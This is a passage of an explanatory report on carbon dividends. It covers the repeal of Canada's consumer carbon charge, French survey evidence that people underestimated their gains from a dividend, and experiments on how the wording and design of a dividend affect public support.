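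Ministers and the office disagreed more fundamentally about what to compare the charge with. The office compared it with a Canada that dropped the charge but kept its other climate policies. Ministers objected that this left out the damage from climate change and the cost of cutting the same emissions another way. The office replied that Canada's own emissions are too small to affect its climate much, and that comparing policies is outside its mandate. "Eight out of ten gain" was a fair summary of the cash payments and "most lose" of the broader estimate for 2030, but neither showed what a family would gain or lose if the government replaced the charge with another climate policy.

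### The repeal

The Liberals won the 2019 and 2021 elections with the charge in place, and the Supreme Court rejected the provinces' challenge to it in March 2021. The charge lost political support in 2024. In *Who really killed Canada's carbon tax?*, Katz-Rosene describes how friendly provincial premiers began asking for an end or an alternative to it. The New Democratic Party, which had kept Trudeau's minority government in power, withdrew its support and complained about the charge's burden on working people.

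In January 2025, after Trudeau announced he would resign, another Leger poll for the Canadian Taxpayers Federation found that 64 percent wanted the government to suspend the charge immediately (Terrazzano 2025, *Nearly two-thirds of Canadians want carbon tax suspended*). The two leading candidates to replace him, Mark Carney and Chrystia Freeland, both campaigned on ending the charge. Freeland had announced the rebate's new name when she was finance minister. Carney, a former central banker and United Nations climate envoy, won and signed the order to remove the charge on 14 March 2025, in his first act as prime minister. Households stopped paying it in April and received their last rebate the same month. Carney kept the carbon price for heavy industry.

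The scheme's defenders were mainly experts and officials, although the policy feedback argument predicted that people would defend a payment like this. More than 300 economists signed an open letter supporting the charge in March 2024. Some families stood to lose well over a thousand dollars a year in rebates, and Shiell estimates that the repeal cost low-income households a net CAN$257 to CAN$789 a year, depending on the province. Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada campaigned for the scheme, but the group concedes in its post-mortem that the cancellation took it by surprise and that its volunteers had divided their attention among several climate policies.

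### Rival explanations

Dividend supporters tend to prefer the explanation that people didn't notice the payments, because it leaves the basic idea intact. Catherine McKenna, the environment minister who introduced the charge, said in DW's *How not to sell a climate policy* (2025) that people did not connect the rebate with the carbon price, but noticed the price when they filled their cars. In *General public misunderstands carbon-tax rebates in Canada* (2022), Erick Lachapelle, one of the panel's researchers, suggested posting cheques to make the rebate more visible. Canada never really tried this, since most people who had a bank account on file got a deposit instead.

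The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Many people did not know about the rebate, and in Angus Reid's March 2024 poll, only 9 percent of people who were satisfied with their rebate wanted to abolish the charge, compared with three-quarters of those who thought they paid more than they got back. But opposing the charge could also lead people to think they lose from it. In 2019, far more people knew about the rebate in Saskatchewan than in Ontario, yet fewer supported the charge. Support later collapsed, after the payments had become larger and more frequent.

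Australia had already repealed a carbon price that it introduced in 2012. Tony Abbott, the conservative opposition leader, also campaigned to "axe the tax", and after he won the 2013 election, his government abolished the scheme in 2014. The Labor government had compensated households less visibly, through income tax cuts and help with energy bills. Logg-Scarvell (2025), in *Backlash Against Carbon Pricing in Australia and Canada*, argues that Labor failed to link these benefits to the carbon price. She thinks that Canada's clearer communication helped its scheme last six years, compared with two in Australia. Visible rebates may well have helped, but the Canadian Liberals also won the first two elections after introducing their charge, while Australian Labor lost its first. Canada's separate system for industry also gave large companies less reason to fight the charge on households.

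A broader version of the same complaint is that the government communicated poorly. Aaron Cosbey, a Canadian economist, told Resources for the Future that people never understood why a charge still encourages them to cut emissions if they get the money back. Only in March 2024, five years after the scheme began, did the government launch an experiment on about 3,000 people to compare different messages about the rebate. Katya Rhodes, who studies climate policy at the University of Victoria, doubts that better explanations would have saved it. She told iNFOnews, in *Is carbon pricing a politically feasible climate policy?*, that people in some of her studies became more confused the more information they received about complex climate policies. The experiment with the tax forms also suggests that the facts alone would not have helped much.

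Opposition to the charge was generally not strongest where people lost most, which suggests that real losses did not drive it. In March 2024 a majority wanted to abolish the charge in Alberta and Saskatchewan, where the median household was gaining slightly even after counting lost income. In Ontario, where the median household lost the most, 40 percent wanted to abolish it. People in Alberta and Saskatchewan may have feared for jobs in oil and gas, which a household average does not capture well. The budget officer's estimates probably mattered more as campaign material than as a description of voters' experience.

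Many Canadians blamed the carbon price for inflation. Consumer prices rose more than 19 percent above their 2019 level, and IRPP's *Does emissions pricing hurt affordability?* attributes only a small fraction of that to emissions pricing. Yet in a January 2024 Abacus poll that Shiell cites, 64 percent of people with an opinion agreed that the carbon price was a big reason so many prices had risen. Kathryn Harrison, another of the panel's researchers, told Heatmap that when petrol becomes more expensive, people assume the carbon tax is responsible. Discontent grew along with petrol prices in 2022, especially among Conservatives.

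But support in the government's tracking surveys was still 63 percent at the end of 2022. It fell steeply in 2023, when households were still struggling with higher living costs and Poilievre was telling them that the charge was the cause. That timing suggests that both contributed. The campaign needed a cost-of-living crisis, and the crisis did not turn most people against the charge until politicians connected the two. The surveys cannot separate the two influences, because both affected the whole country at about the same time. Concern about climate change was also declining, which would have weakened support for any climate policy.

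Partisanship largely explains who supported the charge and who ignored the rebate, but it does not fully explain why the charge lost support. The gap between Liberals and Conservatives was already very large in 2019, when the scheme was politically safe. Support later fell well beyond the Conservative base, and by March 2024 only 38 percent of Liberal supporters wanted the charge to rise as planned.

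Hostility to carbon pricing continued after the repeal. A few weeks later, a Léger poll found that more than half of Quebecers wanted to abolish their province's own carbon price (iNFOnews, *Majority of Quebecers think province should end carbon pricing, survey says*). Quebec spends the revenue on green projects and pays no rebate, and its petrol prices had been among the highest in the country since April.

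Many Canadians also doubt that a levy on companies would spare them the cost. In December 2025, Leger (2025) asked who ultimately pays the industrial carbon price that Carney had kept. Forty-three percent thought businesses passed most of it on to consumers, and another 25 percent thought they passed on some. Only 12 percent thought businesses bore most of the cost.

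## France: a dividend most households would gain from and few believed in

In Canada, researchers compared people's guesses with rebates those people had already received. France had a carbon tax but no rebate. After mass protests stopped the tax from rising, two economists asked people about a version that would return the revenue in equal payments. Most households would have gained, but few people thought theirs would, and even fewer approved of the plan.

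### The tax and the Yellow Vests

France introduced a carbon tax of €7 per tonne in 2014, raised it to €44.60 by 2018, and planned to raise it to €86.20 by 2022. Most of the revenue went into the general budget. The economist Thomas Douenne estimates that the increases between 2016 and 2018 took 2.6 times as large a share of income from the poorest tenth of households as from the richest tenth. Over the same period the government cut taxes on labour and capital, which mainly helped people with high incomes.

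In November 2018, when fuel was already expensive, a petition against petrol prices attracted huge support. Hundreds of thousands of people, who became known as the Yellow Vests after the fluorescent jackets they wore, then began to protest at roundabouts and motorway tolls, and in Paris every Saturday. They were angry about the cost of living and about French elites and institutions, but the carbon tax set off the protests. The government soon abandoned the planned increases and froze the tax at €44.60.

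According to Douenne, if the government had returned the revenue in equal payments, the average household in each of the seven lowest income tenths would have gained overall. That made France a good place to test whether the lack of a dividend was the problem.

### What people expected from a dividend

Douenne and Fabre surveyed 3,002 people online in February and March 2019 for their 2022 article, *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*. The sample roughly matched the French population in age, gender, education, occupation, region and size of town. Respondents read that the government was studying a carbon tax increase and would return the revenue to all households. The increase of €50 per tonne would add 11 cents to a litre of petrol and 13 cents to a litre of diesel, and would raise the price of gas by 13 percent and heating oil by 15 percent. Each adult would receive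 €110 a year, for up to two adults per household.

| | Share |
|---|---|
| Households that would gain, according to official household data | 70% |
| Respondents who expected their household to gain | 14% |
| Respondents who expected no effect | 22% |
| Respondents who expected their household to lose | 64% |
| Respondents who approved of the policy | 10% |
| Respondents who disapproved | 70% |

People also misjudged the amount by a lot. Official data implied an average gain of €24 a year per consumption unit, a measure of household size in which the average French household counts as 1.6. *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (Douenne and Fabre, 2020), an earlier version of the study, found that respondents expected to lose €89 on average.

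Some of these expectations were wrong on any reasonable estimate. Before describing the full policy, the researchers asked roughly half the sample to consider a smaller one that taxed only gas and heating oil and paid each adult €50. The companion article *French attitudes on climate change, carbon taxation and other climate policies* (Douenne and Fabre, 2020) reports that 30 percent of the people who used neither fuel still thought they would lose.

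Respondents were just as pessimistic about the full policy's other effects. Only about a fifth thought it would benefit poorer households, and 17 percent thought it would reduce pollution and fight climate change. When asked about its drawbacks, 47 percent said it would penalise rural areas and 43 percent called it a pretext for raising taxes.

### How the researchers estimated each household's gain

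Nobody can say whether a particular respondent is too pessimistic without knowing what that person would really gain. Douenne and Fabre did not have their respondents' energy bills, so they estimated the gain from a few questions about cars and homes:

estimated gain = dividend − extra spending on driving − extra spending on heating + €16

The researchers estimated driving costs from the distance people drove, their car's fuel consumption and the type of fuel. For heating, they used a national housing survey of about 27,000 households to estimate how much the tax would add to the bill for a home of a given size and heating type. They added the €16 so that their predictions would be wrong equally often for winners and losers.

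The table applies the formula in Douenne and Fabre's appendix to a hypothetical couple who have a 90-square-metre home and drive a petrol car 10,000 kilometres a year, using seven litres per 100 kilometres. The driving figure is based on the researchers' assumption that drivers buy somewhat less fuel when prices rise.

| Heating | Dividend | Extra spending on driving | Extra spending on heating | Estimated gain |
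|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | €220 | €46 | €3 | +€187 |
| Gas | €220 | €46 | €128 | +€62 |
| Heating oil | €220 | €46 | €224 | −€34 |

The researchers tested the method on a separate official survey of 10,342 households whose energy bills were on record. About 83 percent of predicted winners would have gained, and about the same share of predicted losers would have lost. This is why they told respondents that the estimate was right in five cases out of six. Most of the mistakes involved households close to breaking even. Among households that stood to gain €100 per consumption unit, the method was right 96 percent of the time.

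The estimates measure only money. If a family drives less because petrol is more expensive, the formula counts the lower fuel spending as a saving but does not account for the trips the family may miss. This makes the policy look a little better than it would feel. But even when Douenne and Fabre assumed that nobody would cut back at all, they found that 77 percent of respondents had underestimated their gain, compared with 89 percent under the normal assumptions.

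### Bad news persuaded people and good news mostly did not

The researchers then used the estimate to tell a random two-thirds of the sample whether a household with their characteristics would win or lose in five cases out of six. These respondents answered the question about their own household again. About three-quarters of them had been told that they would probably win.

| Estimate the person received | What the person had expected | Share who agreed with the estimate afterwards |
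|---|---|---|
| Gain | Gain | 79% |
| Gain | Lose | 12% |
| Loss | Gain | 81% |
| Loss | Lose | 94% |

The 81 percent is imprecise because only a few dozen people had expected to gain and then learned that they would probably lose. Its 95 percent interval runs from 65 to 91 percent, which is still far above 12 percent.

About one in six people who were told they would probably gain would have lost, but 47 percent of everyone told this still expected to lose. The doubters generally did not know something about their own household that the formula missed. Among people with large estimated gains, for whom the prediction was almost always correct, only 11 percent of those who had expected to lose changed their minds. However, they did not know how reliable their own estimate was, because everyone read the same "five out of six" figure.

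The economists Rivers, Woerman and Yassin (2023) reanalysed this part of the study for the Institute for Replication, which checks published research. In *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion (2022)*, they looked at the 757 people whose estimated gain or loss was under €50. The original article had found that in this group, people who received the good news were 27 percentage points more likely to think they would not lose than people who received the bad news. The economists reproduced that figure, but it fell to about 22 points when they corrected a coding error that affected 56 people in the full sample. Most of their other methods also showed a clear effect.

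The 27-point gap is consistent with the 12 percent because it includes people who moved only from expecting a loss to expecting no effect. It also compares the two messages with each other, so part of it comes from bad news making people more pessimistic.

### Motivated reasoning, distrust or uncertainty

Several things could explain why people accepted bad news more readily than good. People who already disliked the tax may have engaged in motivated reasoning. Distrust may also have played a part. The French had just seen their carbon tax fund the general budget, and people who think the government will collect the tax but never pay the dividend will expect to lose whatever the researchers tell them. People who were unsure of their gain and feared a loss may have preferred to assume the worst. Some may simply have made ordinary reasoning errors.

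Households had some reason to fear they would lose money. Douenne found that a dividend would affect households with the same income very differently, depending on where they lived and how they heated their homes. A quarter of the poorest tenth would have lost more than €32 a year per consumption unit, which is more than the median household in the richest tenth would have lost.

Douenne and Fabre looked for motivated reasoning among people whose expectations did not match the estimate, comparing those who corrected their expectations with those who did not. People who had approved of the policy at the start were 18 percentage points more likely to make the correction than those who had disapproved, and so were people with no opinion. Members of the Yellow Vests were 14 points less likely to do so than people who opposed the movement, even after the researchers allowed for their views on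 the policy. People's politics should not have mattered this much if their only difficulty had been with probabilities.

But distrust would produce much the same pattern. People who don't trust the government are more likely to oppose its taxes and to join protests against it, and they may also distrust researchers who write about a policy the government is studying. When Rivers and colleagues used a more flexible statistical model, the message still seemed to have less effect on Yellow Vests supporters, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The gap between people who had initially accepted the policy and those who had rejected it grew larger, so prior opinion of the tax does seem to matter, though their analysis does not show why.

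The most distinctive evidence for motivated reasoning is that approving of the policy made more difference to how educated people responded than to how less educated people did. This fits the theory that educated people are better at explaining away facts they dislike. But the estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, and educated opponents may have known more about where the revenue from the real tax had gone.

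In a 2020 working paper, Douenne and Fabre reported robust evidence for motivated reasoning. They were more cautious in the published article, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022). In its abstract they describe the results as "consistent with distrust, uncertainty, or motivated reasoning", and in the appendix they call for research with a different design to weigh these explanations. Such a study could vary who delivers the estimate, or offer some people a credible guarantee that the payment will arrive. If either change made people more likely to believe they would gain, distrust would be a large part of the explanation.

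A government introducing a new dividend could reduce distrust by paying people before it raises the levy, but this would do less to persuade people who had already decided against the tax. Canada's experience suggests that payments alone are not enough to win support.

### How much it matters to believe in a gain

People who expect to gain from a policy are more likely to approve of it, but, as in Canada, approving of it could also make them more likely to expect a gain. To measure how expecting a gain affects approval, the researchers needed something that would change people's expectations but was unrelated to their politics.

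Later in the survey, all respondents considered another version of the policy, with the same tax but payments only for adults in the poorest 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent by income. The payments ranged from €550 a year in the narrowest version to €220 in the broadest. Someone whose income was higher than that of 35 percent of adults had an equal chance of seeing the 30 percent version, which would pay them nothing, or the 40 percent version, which would pay them €270. Chance could therefore determine which of two people with the same income would be paid.

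Suppose that being eligible adds 20 percentage points to the share of people who think they won't lose, and 10 points to the share who accept the policy. If eligibility affects acceptance only by changing what people expect for themselves, then changing one person's belief would raise that person's chance of accepting by 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, or 50 percentage points. The researchers did this calculation with the real data, adjusting for income and for differences in how much people liked each version.

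They found that believing one would not lose raised acceptance by about 53 percentage points. Acceptance means any answer other than "No", including "don't know". The effect on approval, meaning a "Yes", was about 34 points. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent intervals of roughly 27 to 79 points for acceptance and 12 to 56 for approval.

A second method gave almost the same result for approval, 35 points. It compared people whose estimated gain was just above zero, who read that they would win, with people whose estimated gain was just below zero, who read that they would lose. The two groups had nearly identical finances, so they differed mainly in the message they read. Rivers and colleagues did not check the effect of belief on approval.

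The researchers similarly studied belief in the policy's environmental effect by telling a randomly chosen group of respondents that scientists agreed a carbon tax would reduce pollution. This raised the share who did not reject that claim by only about five points, but in a 2022 summary of the article, Douenne and Fabre estimate that the people it convinced became about 40 points more likely to support the policy. This estimate is very uncertain because the information changed so few minds.

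Believing they would not lose made people much more likely to approve of the policy, but information had only a small effect on approval because it changed few people's beliefs. Among respondents who received a favorable estimate, the share who thought they would at least not lose rose from 40 to 53 percent. If everyone who changed their mind became 34 percentage points more likely to approve, approval in this group would rise by 13 percent of 34, or between four and five points. Approval among everyone who received an estimate, favorable or not, rose from 10.4 to 16.8 percent. Part of that rise may have come from hearing about the policy a second time, or from a wish to please the researchers.

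The same reasoning limits what a government could expect from correcting everyone's beliefs. The 2020 working paper predicted about 90 percent approval if people knew their true gain and also believed that the policy was effective and helped the poor. That figure relies partly on comparing people who already held these beliefs with people who did not, and the first group probably liked the policy for other reasons too. The estimates based on random differences apply to people whom a message or a payment rule could persuade. The paper notes that people who were open to the good news were also more favourable to the tax, so hardened opponents might respond less even if they were convinced.

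### A survey taken during the protests

Respondents were judging a policy the government had not proposed, and their answers had no consequences. They also answered during the protests, amid a national argument about fuel taxes. Ten percent approval is therefore a poor guide to what the French think of carbon taxes in calmer times.

Other polls found much more support. In July 2018, a few months before the protests, a survey by ADEME, the French environment agency, found that 48 percent thought a higher carbon tax was desirable. In another poll in March 2019, 21 percent said they would accept a return to the planned increases in 2021. In 2022 Douenne and Fabre cited ADEME's surveys as showing that about half the population accepted an increase either before or after the protests, and concluded that opinion on the subject is volatile.

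The polls also asked different questions. ADEME asked about an unspecified increase, while Douenne and Fabre told people how much more they would pay for fuel. Later in their survey, Douenne and Fabre asked the same respondents whether they would accept a higher carbon tax if the revenue went back to all households. This question didn't mention prices, and 37 percent said yes. It appeared in a list of possible uses for the money and offered different answers, so the missing prices may not explain the whole rise in support. Still, the result suggests that much of the support for a dividend disappears when people see how much more they would pay.

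Even without the prices, an equal payment to everyone was the least popular of the nine uses, and funding cleaner transport was the most popular. According to Douenne and Fabre, 61 percent would accept a higher carbon tax if it funded a cut in value-added tax, and 55 percent would accept one that compensated people who could not easily use less fuel. The value-added tax cut would help poor households less than equal payments, because they spend less and so pay less of the tax.

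## Experiments on the wording and design of carbon dividends

In France, telling people that they would probably gain from a carbon dividend changed few minds. Governments can also give the levy a friendlier name, explain it at greater length, say what the money is for, or change the rules so that people can more easily see what they would gain. Researchers have tested all of these changes in experiments, mostly on hypothetical policies. Most had modest effects, though support for one rewritten policy was 35 percentage points higher than for the original.

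### Names, explanations and uses of the money

A policy's name has some effect on public support. In 2017 Baranzini and Carattini reported that people in Switzerland supported a carbon tax more when it was called a "climate contribution". A new name probably helps less once people have an opinion of the levy. Canada gave its carbon rebate a clearer name in 2024 but abolished it a year later.

People also care about who is taxed. Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Support for Inefficient Environmental Policy Instruments* that people preferred a tax on producers to a tax on consumers, even when both had the same effect on the environment. This preference reflected what they thought each tax would do to their electricity bills. But if producers pass the whole tax on to their customers, bills are the same either way, so the producer tax's advantage could shrink when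 opponents start talking about prices.

In an experiment reported in *Public support for carbon taxes varies across countries*, Bulut and Samuel (2025) asked 4,664 people in China, Germany, India and the UK to rate three carbon tax proposals each, on a scale from −5 to +5. The proposals varied at random in tax level and use of revenue. Some also stated how much the tax would cut emissions, how much it would add to household costs, or which other countries would introduce a similar tax.

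Naming a use for the revenue generally raised support, but the most effective use varied by country: equal payments in Germany and China, payments to poorer households in India, and welfare spending in the UK. Spending on adaptation to climate change raised the average rating by only 0.08 points (95 percent interval −0.01 to 0.18). By comparison, average ratings ranged from 0.01 in Germany to 3.25 in India.

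Information about emissions raised support nearly as much as naming a use for the revenue did. But when people read that the tax would raise an average household's costs by 1.2 to 2.9 percent, depending on the tax's level, support fell by about twice as much as equal payments raised it. On those figures, a proposal that mentions both the dividend and the cost would get less support than one that mentions neither. In the French survey, too, far more people accepted a carbon tax with a dividend when the question left out the price increases.

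The evidence on public support for equal payments is conflicting. PIK's *Revenue distribution increases public acceptance of carbon pricing* (2024) summarises an analysis of 70 surveys, with about 113,000 respondents in 26 countries. Respondents consistently preferred a carbon price with a stated use for the revenue to one without, but they liked climate-friendly investment best and were relatively sceptical of equal payments. Jan Steckel, one of the researchers, thinks many people doubt that a carbon price alone helps the climate, so they want the revenue spent on doing so.

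Woerner and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They asked people to vote on a carbon price under five plans for the revenue. According to a summary by the Public Policy Institute (2025) at Nova, a Portuguese business school, a carbon price that funded equal payments won substantially more votes than one that funded climate projects, larger payments for poorer people, or the general budget. The most popular plan paid people a fixed sum in advance, based on the revenue the government expected to collect. Advance payment might reassure people who think the government will keep the money. However, people voted only on a proposal, so the experiment did not test whether they would defend the payment years later.

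Raising the payment doesn't always increase support either. Mölk, Bottner and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Monotone Carbon Tax Preferences and Rebate-Earmarking Synergies*, asked 1,216 people in Austria to choose between versions of a higher fuel tax. A yearly rebate of €100 was more popular than one of €200 or €300. The researchers suggest that people may worry that a large rebate leaves too little for other purposes. An increase of 25 cents per litre could win a majority if it came with a moderate rebate and the rest of the money went to public transport or climate protection, but no version could if the rest went to the general budget. Students recruited participants by forwarding a link, so the sample was not fully representative in age and education, though the results stayed mostly the same after weighting.

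*How Malleable Are Pro-environmental Preferences*, a survey experiment in Luxembourg, found that telling people that congestion charges tend to become more popular after they begin had little or no effect on attitudes, while telling another group that carbon tax revenue went to redistribution and energy-efficient investments had a large positive effect. Because respondents heard about both uses of the revenue together, redistribution may explain only part of that effect.

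### Rebates with and without campaign arguments

Respondents in these experiments usually judge a policy without hearing anyone attack it. Fremstad and colleagues tested the effect of such attacks in a 2021 survey of 1,430 people in the United States and 1,525 in Switzerland. Everyone read about a carbon tax and saw an estimate of its monthly cost to a household of their size and income.

The researchers randomly varied whether the tax was $50 or $230 per tonne, whether the description included a rebate, and whether it included arguments from both sides. That made eight groups in each country, with a little under 200 people in each. The rebate groups also read that people who emit less than average would make money, and saw how much their own household would receive.

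Without the arguments, the rebate clearly helped. The table shows the share who supported the tax.

| Country and tax rate | Without a rebate | With a rebate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, $50 | 58% | about 70% | +11.5 points |
| United States, $230 | 50% | about 70% | +20.3 points |
| Switzerland, $50 | 45% | 57% | +11.8 points |
| Switzerland, $230 | 35% | 47% | +11.8 points |

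Each difference has a margin of error of about ten points. In the United States, most of the increase in support came from people on lower incomes, who also stood to benefit most from the policy. The rebate raised support by 24 points in the poorest fifth and by 36 points in the next fifth.

The other half of the respondents also read one sentence from each side. Supporters called the tax vital for fighting climate change and said it would create millions of jobs and save billions of dollars on natural disasters. Opponents called it badly designed and said it would raise energy costs by billions and hurt the economy without cutting much pollution. The survey attributed these views to environmentalists and business groups or, for some Americans, to Democrats and Republicans.

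Among people who read the arguments, the rebate no longer had a statistically significant effect on overall support in either country. In the United States the estimate was still positive, and the effect remained significant among independents but disappeared among poorer households. In Switzerland the effect disappeared entirely.

A significant effect in one half of a sample and an insignificant one in the other do not prove that the effect differs between them, but the paper's standard errors allow a rough check. Averaged over the two tax rates, the rebate raised American support by about 16 points among respondents who were given no arguments. The other half was almost the same size, so an insignificant effect there had to be below about seven points. The arguments therefore seem to have reduced the effect by at least nine points, which is close to the smallest change the experiment could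 reliably detect. This is reasonably good evidence that the arguments shrank the gain, but weaker evidence that they eliminated it.

Neither side's sentence mentioned the rebate. In a real campaign, supporters could keep reminding people of the money, but opponents could dispute the amounts and repeat their claims for months. Everyone in the experiment, by contrast, had just read an accurate estimate. Fremstad and colleagues think their short messages may understate the effect of real politics.

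The Swiss survey ran from 4 to 17 June 2021, around the referendum on the CO2 Act, so respondents had already heard weeks of campaigning about costs. This makes the result odd, because one more sentence from each side is unlikely to have added much to what they knew. The sentences may instead have reminded people that the tax was a political dispute and led them to answer according to the side they were on.

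Of the Swiss respondents who saw the high tax with a rebate and no arguments, 47.1 percent supported it, while 48.4 percent of voters backed the real law. Fremstad and colleagues see this similarity as a sign that the survey was realistic. It is modest evidence, because the survey figure has a margin of error of about seven points and the vote was about much more than the rebate.

### Two defeats in Washington State

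In November 2016 voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax that would have returned most of its revenue through a lower sales tax, along with help for low-income workers and tax cuts for manufacturers. About 41 percent voted for it. In 2018 they rejected a second measure, which called the charge a "fee" and would have spent the money mainly on clean energy and other environmental projects. About 43 percent voted for that one.

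Polls and focus groups have often found that a refund makes a hypothetical carbon tax more popular. But as the climate newsletter Volts points out, voters in Washington State still rejected a carbon tax measure in 2016. The measure would have cut other taxes, and most people would not have received a separate payment, although Volts describes it as a fee-and-dividend policy. Its defeat is therefore better evidence that polls can overstate support for a carbon tax than that voters dislike equal payments.

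Opposition came from the left as well as the right. In Carbon Tax Center's *The Unique Power of Carbon Taxes* (2020), a supporter of such taxes blames left-wing groups, including Food and Water Watch, for the 2016 defeat. The second measure avoided the word "tax" and would have spent its revenue on the kind of projects that do well in surveys, but it still lost, with a vote share less than three points higher. The campaigns and electorates also differed, so nobody can say exactly how much the new name and spending plan affected the result.

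### Money that everyone shares

Vora's *Policy Blind Spots* offers a more hopeful explanation for the low support. People may reject a carbon dividend because they make a particular mistake when they work out what it would do for them. If so, a policy that prevents the mistake should be more popular, whatever people think of taxes.

Vora, an economist at the University of Wyoming, first looked for the mistake in a laboratory game with no mention of policy, politics or pollution. Fifty-six people each played 30 rounds for money. In each round, the player was one buyer among 1,000 robots. Each could buy up to four objects and resell them at set values. A computer made all the purchases and always chose the most profitable ones, so players could not lose money through poor choices of what to buy.

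Each player decided whether to accept or reject a "feature". In some rounds it was a tax on every object, with the proceeds shared equally among all the buyers. In others it was a subsidy, with the cost shared equally. In some rounds, the proposal was to remove an existing feature.

In one round, an object cost 65 francs, the game's currency. The player could resell one object for 90 francs and the next for only 60, so the computer bought one for the player. Each robot bought two because it could resell both at a profit. The proposed tax of 20 francs per object would not have changed anyone's purchases. The player would have paid 20 francs more and received about 40 francs as an equal share of the proceeds, because each robot bought twice as much. Accepting the tax was worth 20 francs, or one dollar, but a player who ignored the shared money would have seen only a loss of 20 francs.

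Players chose the less profitable option in 26 percent of cases. The rate was 40 percent when the shared money mattered more than the effect on the player's own purchases, and 21 percent when it mattered less. Vora also asked players how much each choice was worth to them. In rounds where the tax or subsidy left everyone's purchases unchanged, they counted the shared money at about half its value and the effect on their own purchases at close to full value. Across all rounds, they counted the shared money at about a fifth of its value.

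The subsidies helped rule out other explanations. People who dislike intervention, or who exaggerate every loss, would turn down too many taxes and too many subsidies. People who overlook shared money turn down good taxes but accept bad subsidies, because they don't notice their share of the bill. Vora found some exaggeration of losses, but overlooking the shared money cost the players more than twice as much. With only 56 players, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference in error rates is large.

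### Fee and dividend, penalty and reward

Under a carbon tax with a full dividend, which Vora calls "fee and dividend", a person's net gain is, as before:

net gain = rate × (average emissions − own emissions)

Vora proposed replacing the levy and the dividend with a single payment. Under "penalty and reward", people pay the rate on each tonne they emit above the average or receive it for each tonne below. The same formula therefore gives a person's net gain.

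Suppose the rate is $100 per tonne, average emissions are 15 tonnes a year, and a person emits 12.

| | Fee and dividend | Penalty and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Person pays | $1,200 | nothing |
| Person receives | $1,500 | $300 |
| Net gain | $300 | $300 |
| Net gain after emitting one more tonne | $200 | $200 |

The last row shows that the incentive is the same too. An extra tonne costs this person $100 under either policy, through a higher tax bill or a smaller reward. The government also breaks even either way, because total penalties equal total rewards.

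The two policies look different to someone who overlooks shared money, because penalty and reward has no separate dividend to overlook. If the person in the table counts only half the dividend, $750, the fee and dividend appears to cost them $450 a year. Someone who makes this mistake expects to gain only if they emit less than half the average, which is 7.5 tonnes here. Those who make it and emit between 7.5 and 15 tonnes expect to lose, although they would gain.

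The equality holds only if the threshold matches the average for the same period, the rates are the same, and the payments arrive on time. The government also has to return all the revenue, which Switzerland did not do.

### The survey result

Vora tested the two policies in an online survey of Americans in summer 2023. The sample was 40 percent Republican, 40 percent Democratic and 20 percent independent. In the main version, people read both descriptions together and rated each policy from −100 to +100. Vora counted a rating of 5 or more as support.

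On that measure, 48 percent supported fee and dividend and 83 percent supported penalty and reward. Seventy-one percent rated penalty and reward higher than fee and dividend, while 17 percent rated it lower. The average gap was 49 points on the 200-point scale. A solid majority of both left-leaning and right-leaning respondents supported penalty and reward, and people on the right rated it more highly than people on the left rated fee and dividend.

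Explaining who would gain and lose had a much smaller effect on support. One group read an added sentence saying that people with below-average emissions would receive more than they paid and people with above-average emissions would pay more than they received. Another group read that experts expected most people to gain or lose in this way. These additions raised the share who supported fee and dividend by at most 3 percentage points, but only 50 people saw each one, so a gain of ten points could easily have gone undetected. In a separate sample, where people saw one policy at a time, the added sentences raised the average rating by 11 and 14 points, although neither increase was statistically significant.

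That second sample of 331 people is also a check on the main result, because people who see two policies side by side may exaggerate the difference between them. When Vora looked only at the first policy each person saw, the average rating was −19 for fee and dividend and +19 for penalty and reward. That 38-point gap is still large, but about a quarter smaller than the gap in the main version. The 83 percent figure comes from the side-by-side version, so it probably overstates how favorably people would react to penalty and reward by itself.

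### Wording, redesign or an attractive name

The survey's two policy descriptions differed in several ways at once. One was of "carbon fees and rebate payments" and the other of "carbon penalties and rewards". The first began with a tax on emissions and the government collecting the money. In the second, the tax applied only to emissions above the average, and people who emitted less would get a bigger reward. "Reward" is a pleasant word, and many people may find it fair to charge only heavy polluters.

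Vora's best evidence that the structure matters comes from differences between individuals. The survey respondents also played 15 rounds of the laboratory game, which scored how much each of them neglected shared money. The gap between the two policies was 33 points larger among people with above-average neglect than among the rest. These people rated fee and dividend lower than the rest did, but not penalty and reward. If the attractive name alone explained the gap, there would be little reason for the name's appeal to depend on how someone played a game about robots and resale values. The score was almost unrelated to people's politics.

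But neglect explains only part of the gap. In Vora's simplest statistical model, people who showed no neglect in the game and made neither of the two other mistakes Vora asked about still rated penalty and reward about 36 points higher. Fifteen choices give only a rough measure of a person's reasoning, which would make neglect look less important than it is. Even so, the name, the description and people's sense of fairness could still explain much of the gap.

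Another mistake was to think that people would spend their dividend on the taxed fuel. About 60 percent of respondents agreed with this or weren't sure, and the gap was about 16 points larger among them. Vora cites research on British Columbia's payments, which found that people spent relatively little of the money on fossil fuels. For both policies, people's ratings depended more on whether they thought the policy would cut emissions than on how they expected it to affect their own finances. Penalty and reward may appeal to people partly by making the incentive easier to see.

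A government would also have to decide whether to adopt penalty and reward as a policy or only as a way of describing one. Fuel companies can pay a carbon tax without anyone tracking individual customers, but a penalty that depends on a person's total emissions requires someone to add up that person's petrol, heating and other purchases. Tracking use is easy for electricity or water, where one supplier already has the records, but hard for carbon in general.

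Vora suggests giving everyone credits that match the average emissions of the previous period. People could use them to buy fuel tax-free or exchange them for cash. The credits would be worth the same as a dividend, but drivers would pay no tax at the pump until they had used them up. This redesign would remove the cost that Canadians saw at every fill-up.

Vora also proposes running a fee and dividend but describing it as penalty and reward, which need not be misleading because the net result is the same. This would be much cheaper, but drivers would still pay the full charge each time they bought fuel, so someone who had heard that only heavy polluters pay might reasonably feel deceived.

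### Whether the advantage would survive a campaign

Vora did not show participants an argument against either policy. Vora suggests that people who understand a policy easily may be harder to mislead, which is plausible. But in the study by Fremstad and colleagues, two sentences of argument removed much or all of the rebate's advantage, even though participants had read that low emitters would make money and had seen their own household's figures.

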